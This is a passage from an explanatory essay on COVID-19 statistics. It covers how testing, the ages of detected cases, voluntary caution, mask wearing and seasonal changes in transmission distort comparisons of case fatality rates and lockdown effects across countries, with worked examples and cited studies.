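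Di Bari and colleagues argued that wide testing, followed by isolation, had saved lives. By 3 April, Veneto had 1.17 deaths per 10,000 inhabitants and Lombardy had 8.26. Isolation may well have helped, but a comparison of four regions cannot separate its effect from that of the initial outbreak's size. Lombardy had more infections to begin with, which would have raised both its deaths and the share of its tests that came back positive, whatever its testing policy.

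By the end of June, Italy had run more tests per head than Germany (5.4 million tests in total, against Germany's 5.9 million), but its CFR was still three times as high. The published rate is cumulative, so testing more people in May did not add the infections that Italy had missed in March to the denominator.

#### How a change in testing bends the case curve

The number of cases is the number of tests multiplied by positivity, the share of tests that are positive, so a case curve reflects changes in testing as well as infection. *Are official confirmed cases and fatalities counts good enough* examined a period of decline in Lombardy when daily cases halved about every 28 days. Over the same period, the number of tests doubled every 32 days and positivity halved every 15 days. With a generation time of five days, the decline in cases corresponds to an R of 0.88, and the decline in positivity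 to an R of 0.79.

Either the case count or positivity can mislead, depending on who is tested. If the people tested were a random sample of the population, positivity would track infections and the case count would mislead. If the additional tests went only to healthy people who had no reason to think they were infected, they would find almost no cases, so the case count would be right and positivity would fall even if infections did not. Real testing programmes lie between these extremes, and positivity cannot show where. Positivity is most useful as a warning, because when it and the case count move in opposite directions, testing has probably changed.

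Changes in testing can reverse the apparent result of a reopening. Suppose infections fall by 20 per cent in the two weeks after shops open, but the number of tests rises by half and the number of cases found rises in proportion. The case count then goes up by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), and the reopening looks like a failure. It would look like a success if infections rose by 20 per cent while testing fell by a third, because the count would fall by 20 per cent.

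#### What antibody surveys can correct

Blood tests for antibodies estimate ascertainment more directly, because they can detect past infections in people who never had a swab test. For example, a country of 10 million people with 50,000 recorded cases and 2,500 deaths has a CFR of 5 per cent. If a survey of randomly chosen residents finds antibodies in 3 per cent, about 300,000 people have had the virus. Swab testing has therefore found one infection in six, and the IFR is about 0.8 per cent.

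Such surveys are less reliable where few people have had the disease. If the blood test is positive for 1 per cent of people who were never infected, about a third of the positives in this example are false. The true number of infections is about 200,000, and the IFR rises to 1.2 per cent. A survey also shows only how many people have been infected so far, so it cannot correct the daily curve. The IFR rises steeply with age, so two countries with perfect surveys and equally good hospitals would still have different IFRs if the virus had reached more old people in one of them.

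### Lower in every age group, higher overall

The effect of age is clearest in a comparison of Italy with China. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared Italy's first 8,026 cases with a known age, reported by 9 March, with 44,672 Chinese cases reported by 17 February. Italy's overall CFR was almost twice China's. Yet Italian patients had died less often than Chinese patients in every ten-year age group except the under-tens, where nobody had died in either country. The table uses their figures, with everyone under 60 combined.

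| Age of patient | CFR in Italy | CFR in China | Share of Italian cases | Share of Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 40% | 69% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | | |

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. It arises here because an overall CFR is an average of the rates at each age, weighted by the number of cases at that age. People over 70 made up 41 per cent of Italian cases and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, so the high fatality rates among older people had much more weight in the Italian average.

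Von Kügelgen and colleagues then asked how much of the difference came from age. In their model, a country affects the death rate among its cases indirectly, through the ages of people with confirmed infections, and directly, through everything else, including hospitals, air pollution and the consequences of policy. To measure the indirect effect, they combined China's death rates at each age with the ages of the Italian cases. This raised the overall CFR by 3.3 points, from 2.3 to 5.6 per cent. To measure the direct effect, they kept the ages of the Chinese cases and applied Italy's death rates at each age, which lowered the CFR by 0.8 points.

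Together these effects come to 2.5 points, while the actual difference was 2.2, because the lower Italian death rates reduce the CFR more when patients are older. The reduction is 0.8 points among cases with China's ages but 1.1 among cases with Italy's, and 3.3 minus 1.1 is 2.2.

#### What changed in Italy after mid-March

Italy's advantage within age groups soon disappeared. When von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the calculation with later Italian reports, the age effect stayed between 3 and 3.5 points, but the direct effect turned positive in mid-March and kept rising. By late May the total difference from China was 11.4 points. The shift to a positive direct effect coincided with reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse, though the researchers say they can only speculate about the cause.

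Overcrowded hospitals probably caused some deaths, but the delay between diagnosis and death would have produced some of the same pattern. In the report of 9 March, when many cases were only days old, three of 1,453 patients in their fifties had died, or 0.2 per cent. By late May the rate for that age group was 2.7 per cent. The Chinese figures stopped at 17 February, before many of the patients had recovered or died.

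Evidence from Lombardy also casts some doubt on the idea that care steadily worsened. Poletti, Tirani and colleagues (2020), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality ratio and associated risk factors*, estimated the IFR there from people whom contact tracers had identified, with help from antibody tests. In the figures that von Kügelgen and colleagues reproduce, 42 of 1,423 infected people (3.0 per cent) died in the period before 16 March, and 18 of 1,358 (1.3 per cent) in the period after it. So the IFR in this group fell while the national CFR was climbing. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 60 deaths. Overcrowding may still have had an effect, because people infected in early March would have needed a hospital bed when the wards were fullest.

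### Splitting the gap between Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy have similarly old populations, so a comparison between them removes one obvious difference between Italy and China. Dudel, Riffe and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods*, used a technique that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It splits the difference between two CFRs into a part due to the ages of the cases and a part due to the death rates at each age. If P is the share of cases in an age group and C is the CFR in that group, then for countries 1 and 2

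age part = sum over age groups of (P₁ − P₂) × (C₁ + C₂) ÷ 2

fatality part = sum over age groups of (C₁ − C₂) × (P₁ + P₂) ÷ 2

Each part sets whatever it holds constant to the average of the two countries, so the parts add up exactly to the difference, unlike the direct and indirect effects above.

Dudel and colleagues compared each country with South Korea, which had tested widely and had a CFR of 2.2 per cent. Their results for 30 June, in percentage points, were:

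| Country | CFR | Gap to South Korea | Due to older cases | Due to higher death rates at each age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.6% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 14.0% | 11.8 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

Subtracting the German row from the Italian one gives a rough breakdown of the 9.4-point gap in fatality rates. About 5.9 points came from the older age of Italy's cases and 3.5 from higher death rates at each age. A direct comparison would give slightly different numbers, because the averages in the formula depend on which two countries are compared. Still, the ages of the detected cases probably explain more than half of the gap.

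The fatality rates in Italy and Germany rose for different reasons. Italy's rose from 4.3 per cent on 9 March to 14.0 on 30 June, and nearly all of the increase came from higher death rates within age groups. Germany's rose from 1.8 per cent on 21 March to 4.6, and about 99 per cent of that increase came from a shift in cases towards older people.

The German and Italian series seem to treat the delay between diagnosis and death differently. Germany's CFR of 1.8 per cent on 21 March is much higher than the rates newspapers printed that week. Germany had 10,999 cases on 19 March, so 1.8 per cent two days later implies at least 198 deaths, but the RKI's report of 26 March listed only 149. The most likely explanation is that the German data list each death under the day the health office learned of the case, so the figure for 21 March includes later deaths. The Italian figures for early March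 match the reports published at the time, which contain no later deaths. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent rise in Italy's CFR is due to the delay between diagnosis and death, an effect that the German series had already removed.

### The age of the population and the age of the cases

The people recorded as cases in a country can be much older than its population as a whole. According to Dudel and colleagues, people over 80 make up 7 per cent of Italy's population and 6.5 per cent of Germany's, but they accounted for 25 per cent of Italy's recorded cases and 11 per cent of Germany's. The small difference in population can explain hardly any of the 14-point difference in cases.

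Population age explains more of the difference in fatality rates when the populations differ more in age. Dowd and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of each population caught the virus, and those infected died at Italy's rates for each age group, Italy would have about 303,000 deaths and South Korea 178,000, although South Korea has only slightly fewer people. But even for Italy and China, population age is only part of the answer. If detected cases had the same age distribution as each country's population, China's death rates for each age group would give a CFR of 1.4 per cent for China and 2.7 per cent for Italy. With the actual ages of the cases, the same death rates give 2.3 and 5.6 per cent.

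A country's confirmed cases can be older on average than its population either because the virus infects more old people, for instance through families or care homes, or because testing misses more of the young. Liam Smeeth, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, favoured the second explanation for Germany and Italy. He told Perrigo that a country that tests more people will record much younger cases than one that tests fewer, even if the virus has infected similar age groups in both.

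The German trend suggests that he was only partly right. German laboratories expanded their testing between March and June, which should have made the recorded cases younger, but they became older. Dudel and colleagues therefore doubt that test numbers alone can explain the ages of detected cases. In Germany, the virus seems to have spread from younger people into older groups. Drosten had warned of this possibility when he said that outbreaks in care homes would raise the fatality rate.

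#### A strong correlation and its limits

The link between the age of cases and CFR holds beyond these two countries. *Older age groups and country-specific case fatality rates of COVID-19* (Hoffmann and Wolf, 2020) uses figures from twenty European countries, the United States and Canada up to early July. People over 70 made up 19.7 per cent of cases in Germany and 39.5 per cent in Italy. Across all 22 countries, the share of cases over 75 accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in CFR. Each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a CFR 2.5 points higher.

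The figure rises to 96 per cent without France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Hoffmann and Wolf left them out because France had published ages for only a quarter of its cases, Spain had revised its numbers several times, and about two thirds of British cases came from a period when Britain tested mainly in hospitals. Testing mainly in hospitals also makes the correlation hard to interpret. It raises both the age of recorded cases and the CFR, so the two would rise together across countries even if the virus infected the same age groups everywhere.

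### Why death rates within an age group still depend on testing

Comparing people of the same age removes only one of the distortions. For example, two countries could each have 90,000 infections in people under 70, of whom 0.2 per cent die, and 10,000 infections in people over 70, of whom 8.2 per cent die. Each would have 1,000 deaths and an IFR of 1 per cent. Country A finds 40 per cent of the younger infections and 60 per cent of the older ones. Country B tests mainly in hospitals and finds 5 per cent of the younger infections and 40 per cent of the older ones.

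| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 42,000 | 8,500 |
| Overall CFR | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Share of cases over 70 | 14% | 47% |
| CFR under 70 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| CFR over 70 | 13.7% | 20.5% |

The two countries have the same infections and equally good hospitals, and differ only in their testing. Yet Country B appears to have older patients and to lose a larger share of them at every age. Kitagawa's method would attribute about 52 per cent of the gap in overall fatality rates to age and 48 per cent to fatality within age groups. The arithmetic would be correct, but medical care is equally good in both countries, so the fatality part of the decomposition can't be used to measure it. The overall rates are close to those of Germany and Italy in mid-April, though this doesn't prove that testing explains the whole of the real gap.

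The same problem affects the direct effects that von Kügelgen and colleagues calculated for eleven countries and the Diamond Princess. The Netherlands, Sweden and Italy came out worst. The cruise ship was among the best, and von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute its low rates to extensive testing. By mid-April, the Netherlands and Sweden had each run at most about half as many tests per head as Germany, according to figures from Tosi and colleagues. Sweden's place in the ranking therefore partly reflects its testing and can't be read as a judgement on its policy alone.

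Recorded death rates for people over 80 vary widely, from 14.8 per cent in China to 21.4 in Spain, 23.7 in South Korea and 34.5 in Italy (*The confounded crude case-fatality rates (CFR) for COVID-19*). South Korea's higher rate than China's shows that the delay before deaths are recorded affects rates even within an age group. South Korea's rate was 18.3 per cent at the end of March, according to Dowd and colleagues, and had reached 26.3 per cent by 25 May.

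In April, Barone-Adesi and colleagues predicted that Italy's CFR would fall into line with other countries' once it tested more widely. The cumulative rate kept rising, but the prediction was more accurate for new cases. Counting only from mid-July, Oke and Heneghan (2020), in *European Case-Fatality Rates beyond lockdown and the UK’s outlier status*, found a CFR below 3 per cent in every European country except the United Kingdom, whose figure they attributed to the way it recorded deaths. Germany had 129 deaths among 21,000 cases, or 0.6 per cent. The youth of many new patients only partly explained this low rate. In September, Oke, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *Declining COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates across all ages*, reported that the German rate had fallen in every age group. Both better treatment and finding more mild infections would have had that effect.

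## Behaviour that changes without orders

Even a perfect count of infections would not show what a lockdown did, because people did not change their behaviour only when the law changed. Many stayed at home before their government told them to, and many avoided shops and restaurants after they reopened. An analyst who compares infections before and after an order therefore credits it with changes that had already begun, and one who assumes that contacts returned to normal on the reopening date overlooks the caution that continued afterwards.

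### Movement in Germany before and after the contact ban

Most of the evidence on timing comes from mobility data, phone-location records showing how far people travelled or how often they visited shops, workplaces and stations. Bönisch, Wegscheider and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Related Contact Restrictions in Germany*, tracked about 2,000 paid volunteers through a phone app. The median distance travelled was about 15 km a day until 8 March. It began to fall on the weekend of 14 and 15 March, a week before the contact ban. Distances averaged 36 per cent below the level forecast from January and February data between 15 and 21 March, and 61 per cent below it over the next seven days.

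More than half of the fall came before the contact ban, but the states were closing schools in those same days and had already banned large events. How much of the change looks voluntary therefore depends on which order the analyst starts from, and a single national series cannot separate voluntary change from the effect of orders.

The reproduction number had also fallen early. Bönisch and colleagues list the RKI's seven-day R as 3.2 for 10 March and 0.98 for 22 March. People who had fallen ill by 22 March had mostly caught the virus by about 17 March, so transmission slowed sharply before the contact ban could have affected it.

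Movement also began to recover before the rules were relaxed. Distances were lowest at the end of March, at 65 per cent below forecast, and had recovered to 48 per cent below by 9 April, before any shop had reopened. They rose slowly after the first reopenings, and between 26 April and 10 May they were still more than 40 per cent below their earlier level. The seven-day R stayed below 1 throughout this recovery. Bönisch and colleagues suggest that masks, distance-keeping and general awareness made each trip less risky. Mobility data cannot capture such changes, which is a problem for any forecast that derives infections from movement alone, as Imperial College London's Report 20 on Italy did.

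### Two sides of an American border

To separate the effect of fear from the effect of law, an analyst needs to compare people who face the same outbreak under different rules. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) did this across American state and county borders in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*. Illinois ordered its residents to stay at home in March, while neighbouring Iowa never did. Moline and Rock Island in Illinois belong to the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) as Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa. Residents on both sides faced much the same epidemic and read much the same news about it.

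The two economists used records from about 45 million phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses between the start of March and the middle of May. Their main equation has the form

ln(visits) = usual level of the business + level of the commuting zone that week + b × (order in force) + c × (local deaths)

Here b measures the effect of a stay-at-home order. Without the commuting-zone term and local deaths, b is −0.71, which would mean that an order halves the number of visits. With both included, b is −0.08, a reduction of about 7 per cent. The estimates differ because severe outbreaks both frightened customers and led officials to issue orders.

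Visits fell by about 60 per cent in total, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 of those 60 percentage points to the orders. Strictly, the 7 per cent applies only to the visits that would have remained without an order. Of every 100 visits before the pandemic, about 57 would have disappeared without an order and 60 with one, so the orders removed about 3 visits, not 7.

The estimate was about the same whether one side of the border never had an order or both sides had orders that began at different times. Customers did not travel further to shop once an order began, so few seem to have crossed the border to avoid it. Other patterns in the data are consistent with fear of infection. Visits fell more in counties with more deaths. At the lowest point in April, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70 per cent of their visits, compared with about 45 per cent for the quietest fifth.

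Lifting orders also made little difference. Visits fell by 8 per cent when a government imposed an order and rose by 5 per cent when it repealed one, a difference within the margin of error. If other places resembled these, most of the contacts people had lost would not have returned on the day of reopening.

The commuting-zone term absorbs everything that affects both sides of the state border, so the method misses some effects of government orders. If an order in Illinois alarmed people in Iowa, or led a company to close its branches in both states, the equation counts the result as voluntary. It estimates what a stay-at-home order added for the people under it, which is only part of the effect of everything governments did.

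Total visits can also hide changes that matter for infection. Orders restricting bars and restaurants cut visits there by almost 30 per cent and raised visits to food shops by 27 per cent. When people go to the supermarket instead of spending an evening in a bar, the total hardly changes, but they probably spend much less time close to strangers.

### Spending in Denmark and Sweden

Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison between two countries, using the accounts of about 860,000 customers of Danske Bank. Denmark announced a lockdown on 11 March and Sweden did not. The details are in the working-paper version by Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*. For each country they measured how far spending stood above or below the same days of the previous year, before and after 11 March:

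| | Before the Danish lockdown | After, to 5 April | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +2.9% | −25.9% | −28.7 |
| Sweden | +1.3% | −23.5% | −24.8 |

The difference of 3.9 points is their estimate of the effect of the Danish restrictions on spending, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 5. It assumes that the two epidemics were alike at first. Excess deaths and internet searches for "cough" and "fever" did follow similar paths in both countries until early March.

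The small average combines opposite effects in young and old people. Spending by people aged 18 to 29 fell about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden, while spending by people over 70 fell about 5 points less. Andersen and colleagues infer that the restrictions held back young people, who had less to fear from the disease, and made it safer for old people to go out.

Sweden did have a policy, however. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* contrasts Denmark's laws and executive orders with Sweden's guidelines and recommendations. The comparison therefore measures the additional effect of binding rules, beyond that of the pandemic and official advice, over less than four weeks. Spending is also an imperfect measure of contact because the totals include online purchases. Someone who buys a coat online instead of going to a restaurant may spend as much as before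 without meeting anyone.

Phone data suggest a more lasting difference in movement. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* reports that mobility in Denmark and Norway took about two months after the lockdowns ended to return fully to Sweden's level, and attributes the gap to the stronger effect of restrictions. This is also evidence that people do not return to their earlier behaviour as soon as a rule is lifted.

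The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) extended its Danish result to the many countries where spending had collapsed, concluding that they would probably have seen a similarly massive drop without any intervention. The Danish data cannot support so wide a claim. Spending in France and Spain fell about twice as much as in Denmark, under stricter rules and in worse epidemics, and a study of Denmark cannot show how much of the larger fall each caused. *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility* (Woskie, Hennessy and colleagues, 2021) found that time spent away from home fell by about 70 per cent in Spain and 20 per cent in Sweden. It associated mandatory stay-at-home orders with 16.7 per cent less mobility, but countries with such orders often also had more deaths to frighten people into staying home.

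### What the reopening steps changed

*Exiting from Lockdowns* (Franks, Gruss and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, examines how 22 countries lifted restrictions between 1 April and 15 July. It leaves out Sweden because Sweden had no full lockdown to lift. It scores six areas in each country, such as schools, shops and travel, from 3 (closed) to 0 (open), so going from fully closed to fully open took 18 steps. It then estimates how mobility and infections differed some days after each step, allowing for recent cases and deaths, lasting differences between countries, and influences common to all countries on a given date.

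One step initially raised mobility by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the effect faded over about two weeks. Daily cases were about 4 per cent higher after two weeks than they would otherwise have been, and about 8 per cent higher after a month. Daily deaths were 2 per cent higher after a month. The paper's introduction gives larger effects on the weekly trend in cases, 7 per cent after two weeks and 10 per cent after three, so the figures are best treated as rough.

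Effects of this size are hard to see in a national curve. With an R of 0.8 and a generation time of five days, infections fall by 46 per cent in two weeks. If a country takes three steps that each add 4 per cent to cases, the fall is 40 per cent instead.

The IMF economists gave policy a larger role than Goolsbee and Syverson did. Their model explained about two thirds of the variation in mobility. Of that explained part, they attributed 31 per cent to reopening and 17 per cent to recent cases and deaths, which they used as a rough measure of voluntary caution. But people may also have regained confidence for other reasons in the same weeks as the rules changed, and the calculation would then attribute some of that effect to policy. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared neighbouring areas in the American data, the apparent effect of orders shrank to a tenth.

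Franks and colleagues avoided much of this problem in one check by comparing shops with workplaces in the same country on the same day, so that a national change of mood would largely cancel out. They still found 2 to 4 points more mobility for each step, so reopening seems to have had a real effect on movement. But visits to shops and workplaces had already started to recover before the first reopening date.

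Countries that reopened quickly had 10 to 15 per cent more cases after each step than those that reopened slowly. Countries that began reopening early in the decline of their epidemics had 5 to 7 per cent more than those that began later. The economists suggest that this second difference arose because early openers still had many infected people. That would explain a larger number of extra cases but not a larger percentage increase, so other differences between early and late openers probably contributed.

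### How caution pulls R towards 1

Voluntary behaviour also responds to the epidemic itself. When deaths rise, people see fewer others and R falls. When deaths fall, they relax and R rises again. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, built this loop into a standard epidemic model. A simplified version of their formula is

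R = B ÷ (1 + D ÷ 50)

where D is the number of deaths per day and B is what R would be under the country's rules if nobody took extra care. At 50 deaths a day, caution halves R. Suppose the strict country has rules that bring B down to 1.5 and the lenient country has a B of 3. Both start with 10 deaths a day, and deaths are multiplied by R every five days. The sketch ignores immunity and the delay between infection and death.

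| Day | R, strict country | Deaths per day | R, lenient country | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 10 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 15 | 1.50 | 50 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 19 | 1.07 | 90 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 22 | 1.01 | 99 |

By day 20 the two countries have almost the same R, although their rules differ by a factor of two. R settles at 1 in both, because deaths rise when R is above 1, which lowers it, and fall when R is below 1, which raises it. Deaths level off at 50 × (B − 1) a day, which is 25 in the strict country and 100 in the lenient one.

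An analyst who compared only the R values would conclude that the rules made no difference, and mobility data could lead them to the same conclusion. If R is proportional to contacts, people in both countries end up with a third of the contacts that would produce an R of 3. In the lenient country, people make the whole reduction themselves out of fear, while in the strict country the rules account for three quarters of it. Contacts or spending can therefore differ only slightly between countries even when deaths differ greatly, which limits what the similar falls in spending in Denmark and Sweden can prove.

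The loop also hides the effect of a reopening. If the strict country lifts its rules when it has 25 deaths a day, its R jumps to 2 and then drops to 1.07 within fifteen days. By then R looks almost unchanged, but deaths have risen to 90 a day. With realistic delays, the adjustment takes longer and can overshoot. Weitz and colleagues found that deaths oscillate when people respond to them weeks after the infections, and that the swings grow with the delay. Deaths can therefore rise a second time without any change in the rules.

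R does not always tend to 1. If the rules alone hold R at 0.8, deaths fall towards zero and R stays near 0.8, however relaxed people become within those rules. The pull towards 1 starts only when B rises above 1, for instance after a reopening. Gans (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of R̂ = 1*, derived a similar tendency from people who weigh the value of going out against the risk of infection. The tendency is only approximate, and it holds best when few people are infected at once, because otherwise growing immunity also pushes R down. Gans cites estimates for American states and work by Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020), in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, as evidence that R stayed near 1 in many regions after the first phase.

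The data only partly fit the loop. Weitz and colleagues examined 17 American states and found that deaths typically fell more slowly than they had risen, as expected from the model. But in most of these states mobility began to rise before deaths had peaked, which a simple response to deaths cannot explain. They could reproduce the pattern by adding fatigue with distancing and lasting habits, such as mask wearing, that made each contact safer. Germany is another exception, since its seven-day R stayed below 1 for weeks in spring while deaths fell and people moved about more.

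### What orders can add to caution

Syverson still saw a case for restricting contact beyond what people choose for themselves. He told Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take care only until the inconvenience outweighs the reduction in their own risk, and that they ignore the harm of infecting others. Gans's model includes an extreme case, in which a purely selfish person who is already infected has no reason to stay at home. The age pattern in Denmark also fits this explanation, because the restrictions changed spending most among young adults, who had the least to fear for themselves.

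People can also treat orders as information about risk. Franks and colleagues describe a model by Glaeser and others in which lifting a restriction signals that going out has become safer. In the American restaurant data used to test it, stay-at-home orders had a limited effect at first, but activity rose quickly once states reopened. An announcement of new restrictions could likewise persuade people that the danger was serious. People might then change their behaviour before the order took effect, or in places it did not cover, and much of that change would look voluntary in a border comparison.

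Staying at home also costs money, and governments paid part of the cost. Denmark covered 75 per cent of the wages of private-sector employees who were sent home but kept on the payroll. Sweden guaranteed workers up to 90 per cent of their pay while employers cut hours by as much as 80 per cent. Because both countries had such schemes, comparing the two cannot measure the schemes' effect. Some of the caution counted as voluntary in that comparison may have depended on this support.

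A small reduction in contacts can have a large effect when it lasts. If R would be 1.05 and an order reduces it by 7 per cent, R becomes 0.98. After ten generations, or fifty days, daily infections have fallen by about a fifth instead of rising by almost two thirds. Some of that difference would disappear as people relaxed in response to falling deaths. The calculation also assumes that R falls in proportion to contacts, and Goolsbee and Syverson measured visits to businesses rather than infections.

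### Mask rules and mask wearing

Survey data on mask wearing allow a direct comparison between mask rules and what people did. Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, combined about 20 million survey responses with case counts from 92 regions between May and September 2020. They counted respondents as mask wearers if they reported wearing a mask in public most or all of the time over the past week.

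Most of the increase in mask wearing came before governments required it, and national mandates raised wearing by only 8.6 per cent on average. In an earlier survey covering the first wave, 64 per cent of people already wore masks on the day a mandate began, and 75 per cent did three weeks later. In South Korea, the share had levelled off at 94 per cent before the mandate. The Netherlands and Switzerland required masks only on public transport, and three weeks later few people there wore them most of the time. But in Ireland, mask wearing rose strongly with the mandate.

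Leech and colleagues then ran the same epidemic model twice. When they entered the dates of mandates, they found no effect on R. When they entered the share of people wearing masks, they estimated that going from no wearing to universal wearing would lower R by 25 per cent (uncertainty range 6 to 43 per cent). These results are compatible because, if universal wearing lowers R by 25 per cent, an increase of 8.6 percentage points lowers it by about 2 per cent, too little to detect in national case counts.

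The estimated effect of mask-wearing rests on self-reports and observational data, so other precautions that people adopted at the same time could explain some of it. To test whether any rising trend would have produced the same result, the researchers replaced actual wearing with a straight line between its first and last values in each region. The estimated effect fell to 7.6 per cent, with a range that included zero. They also stress that a mandate can reduce transmission where it increases wearing.

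Germany may have been such a place. Leech and colleagues cite a study that found mask-wearing rose by about 40 per cent after local mandates there, far more than other studies found elsewhere. If that means 40 percentage points, their central estimate implies an R about 11 per cent lower. Since the mandates began around the time the first shops reopened, masks could have offset some or all of the rise in transmission from reopening.

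## Season, date of arrival and chance

Like masks, warmer weather may have offset some of the effect of reopening, since European countries reopened in spring, when respiratory viruses usually begin to spread less easily. Governments did not choose the season in which their first wave ended, the date the virus arrived, or whether the first infected travellers happened to infect nobody or dozens of people, but each of these can make one country's policy look better than another's.

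### How much season changes R

In winter people spend more time indoors with less fresh air, and changes in temperature and humidity may affect the airways' defences, according to *Reduction of acute respiratory infections in day-care by non-pharmaceutical interventions*. Heating also dries indoor air, and *As air relative humidity increases, infectivity of SARS-CoV-2 decreases within water droplets* cites studies in which the virus survived longer in dry air. Sunlight is stronger in summer, and *Influence of Seasonality and Public-Health Interventions on the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that high levels of ultraviolet light inactivate the virus. These findings don't show how much the season affects an epidemic, and *Associations between meteorological factors and COVID-19* notes that studies comparing weather with case counts reached very different results.

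Gavenčiak, Monrad and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal variation in SARS-CoV-2 transmission in temperate climates*, did not try to separate these mechanisms and estimated their combined effect in 143 European regions. They took two existing models that relate R to the measures in force and multiplied R by a seasonal factor:

seasonal factor = 1 + γ × cos(2π × days since 1 January ÷ 365)

The factor is highest on 1 January and lowest around 1 July, and γ sets the size of the swing. The central estimate is that R falls by 42.1 per cent from the peak of winter to the peak of summer (uncertainty range 24.7 to 53.4 per cent), which corresponds to a γ of about 0.27. This effect is at least as large as that of most single measures, but smaller than that of all measures combined.

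Milicevic, Djordjevic and colleagues (2026) estimated a much smaller seasonal effect in *Inferring Seasonal Modulation of Early SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility*. They related the early growth of the epidemic in 118 countries to weather and other national characteristics, then calculated how R would change with each country's weather over the year. For temperate countries the average γ was 0.064, which means that R falls by about 12 per cent from winter to summer. Their model explained only about a fifth of the variation among countries held back for testing, and their type of regression shrinks effects towards zero, so the true swing could well be larger. The model also leaves out seasonal changes in behaviour that are not caused by weather.

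### What summer does to a May reopening

Consider a country that reopens on 1 May with an R of 1.1. If people keep the same level of contact for the rest of the year, and immunity plays no role, R changes with the season alone:

| Date | R with a winter-to-summer fall of 42% | With a fall of 25% | With a fall of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 July | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
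| 1 September | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 1 November | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 1 January | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

Under Gavenčiak and colleagues' central estimate of the seasonal effect, infections grow slightly until about 23 May and then shrink. By the end of June, the country has about 15 per cent fewer new infections a day than when it reopened. In constant weather, it would have had three times as many. Observers would probably conclude that the reopening was safe, although the same contacts would produce rapid growth in November. If the seasonal fall were only 12 per cent, infections would more than double by the end of June.

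Seasonal change also makes lockdowns imposed in March look more effective than they were. On the same central estimate, R would have fallen by 19 per cent between 15 March and 1 May without any change in policy or behaviour. An analyst who ignores this attributes the whole fall in R to the lockdown and to people's caution.

The cycle is reversed in the southern hemisphere. If the European curve applied there six months out of phase, a country's R would rise from 1.1 on 1 May to 1.24 by 1 July, and its daily infections would grow nearly eightfold in those two months. A commentator who compared it with the northern country would conclude that one had failed and the other had succeeded, even though people in both had kept the same level of contact. In practice, rising deaths would make people in the southern country more careful, which would narrow the gap.

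The first two global peaks fit this picture. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Semiannual seasonality of COVID-19 with alternating peaks in winter and summer*, date the first to early April 2020, mainly in the northern hemisphere, and the second to early August, mainly in the southern. But both hemispheres had a peak in January 2021, when it was summer in the south. Outcomes also differed widely between countries in the same season. From June to mid-September 2020, Chile had 12 per cent more deaths than expected without a pandemic, while Australia and New Zealand had fewer than expected, partly because reduced contact also prevented flu deaths (figures from *Lessons learned and lessons missed*).

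Season had the least influence where nothing else restrained the virus. Baker, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Susceptible supply limits the role of climate in the early SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, simulated epidemics without control measures and found large outbreaks in every climate, with the peak only slightly later in the southern hemisphere. They warned in May 2020 that summer would not stop the virus. This is compatible with a strong seasonal effect, because if R would be 3 in winter without precautions, a fall of 42 per cent still leaves it at 1.7, high enough for infections to grow. In the spring of 2020, however, restrictions and caution held R close to 1 in much of Europe, so a seasonal change of 10 or 15 per cent could decide whether infections grew or shrank.

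### Separating season from policy with one year of data

The data behind the European estimate run from 22 January to 30 May 2020 and from 1 August 2020 to 9 January 2021. They do not cover June or July, so the summer low point comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The 143 regions help to measure R more precisely, but they all went through the same spring and autumn and provide no data from other years. Anything else that reduced transmission across Europe in spring and raised it in autumn would look like a seasonal effect, and the published uncertainty range does not fully account for that possibility.

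Gavenčiak and colleagues name voluntary caution as one alternative explanation for the seasonal difference. Adding mobility data to the model changed the estimated seasonal effect, γ, by less than 2 per cent, which is evidence against this explanation. But mobility data from phones do not show whether people wore masks or met outdoors. The model also treats school holidays as a control measure rather than as part of the season, so the full difference between winter and summer may be larger than 42 per cent.

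Comparing places with different weather on the same date avoids some of these problems. *Meteorological factors and non-pharmaceutical interventions explain local differences in the spread* did this for 116 Austrian regions. Regions with colder, wetter and cloudier weather and no rules for public events had about twice the transmission of regions with more favourable weather. Weather, measures and mobility together explained more than 60 per cent of the regional variation.

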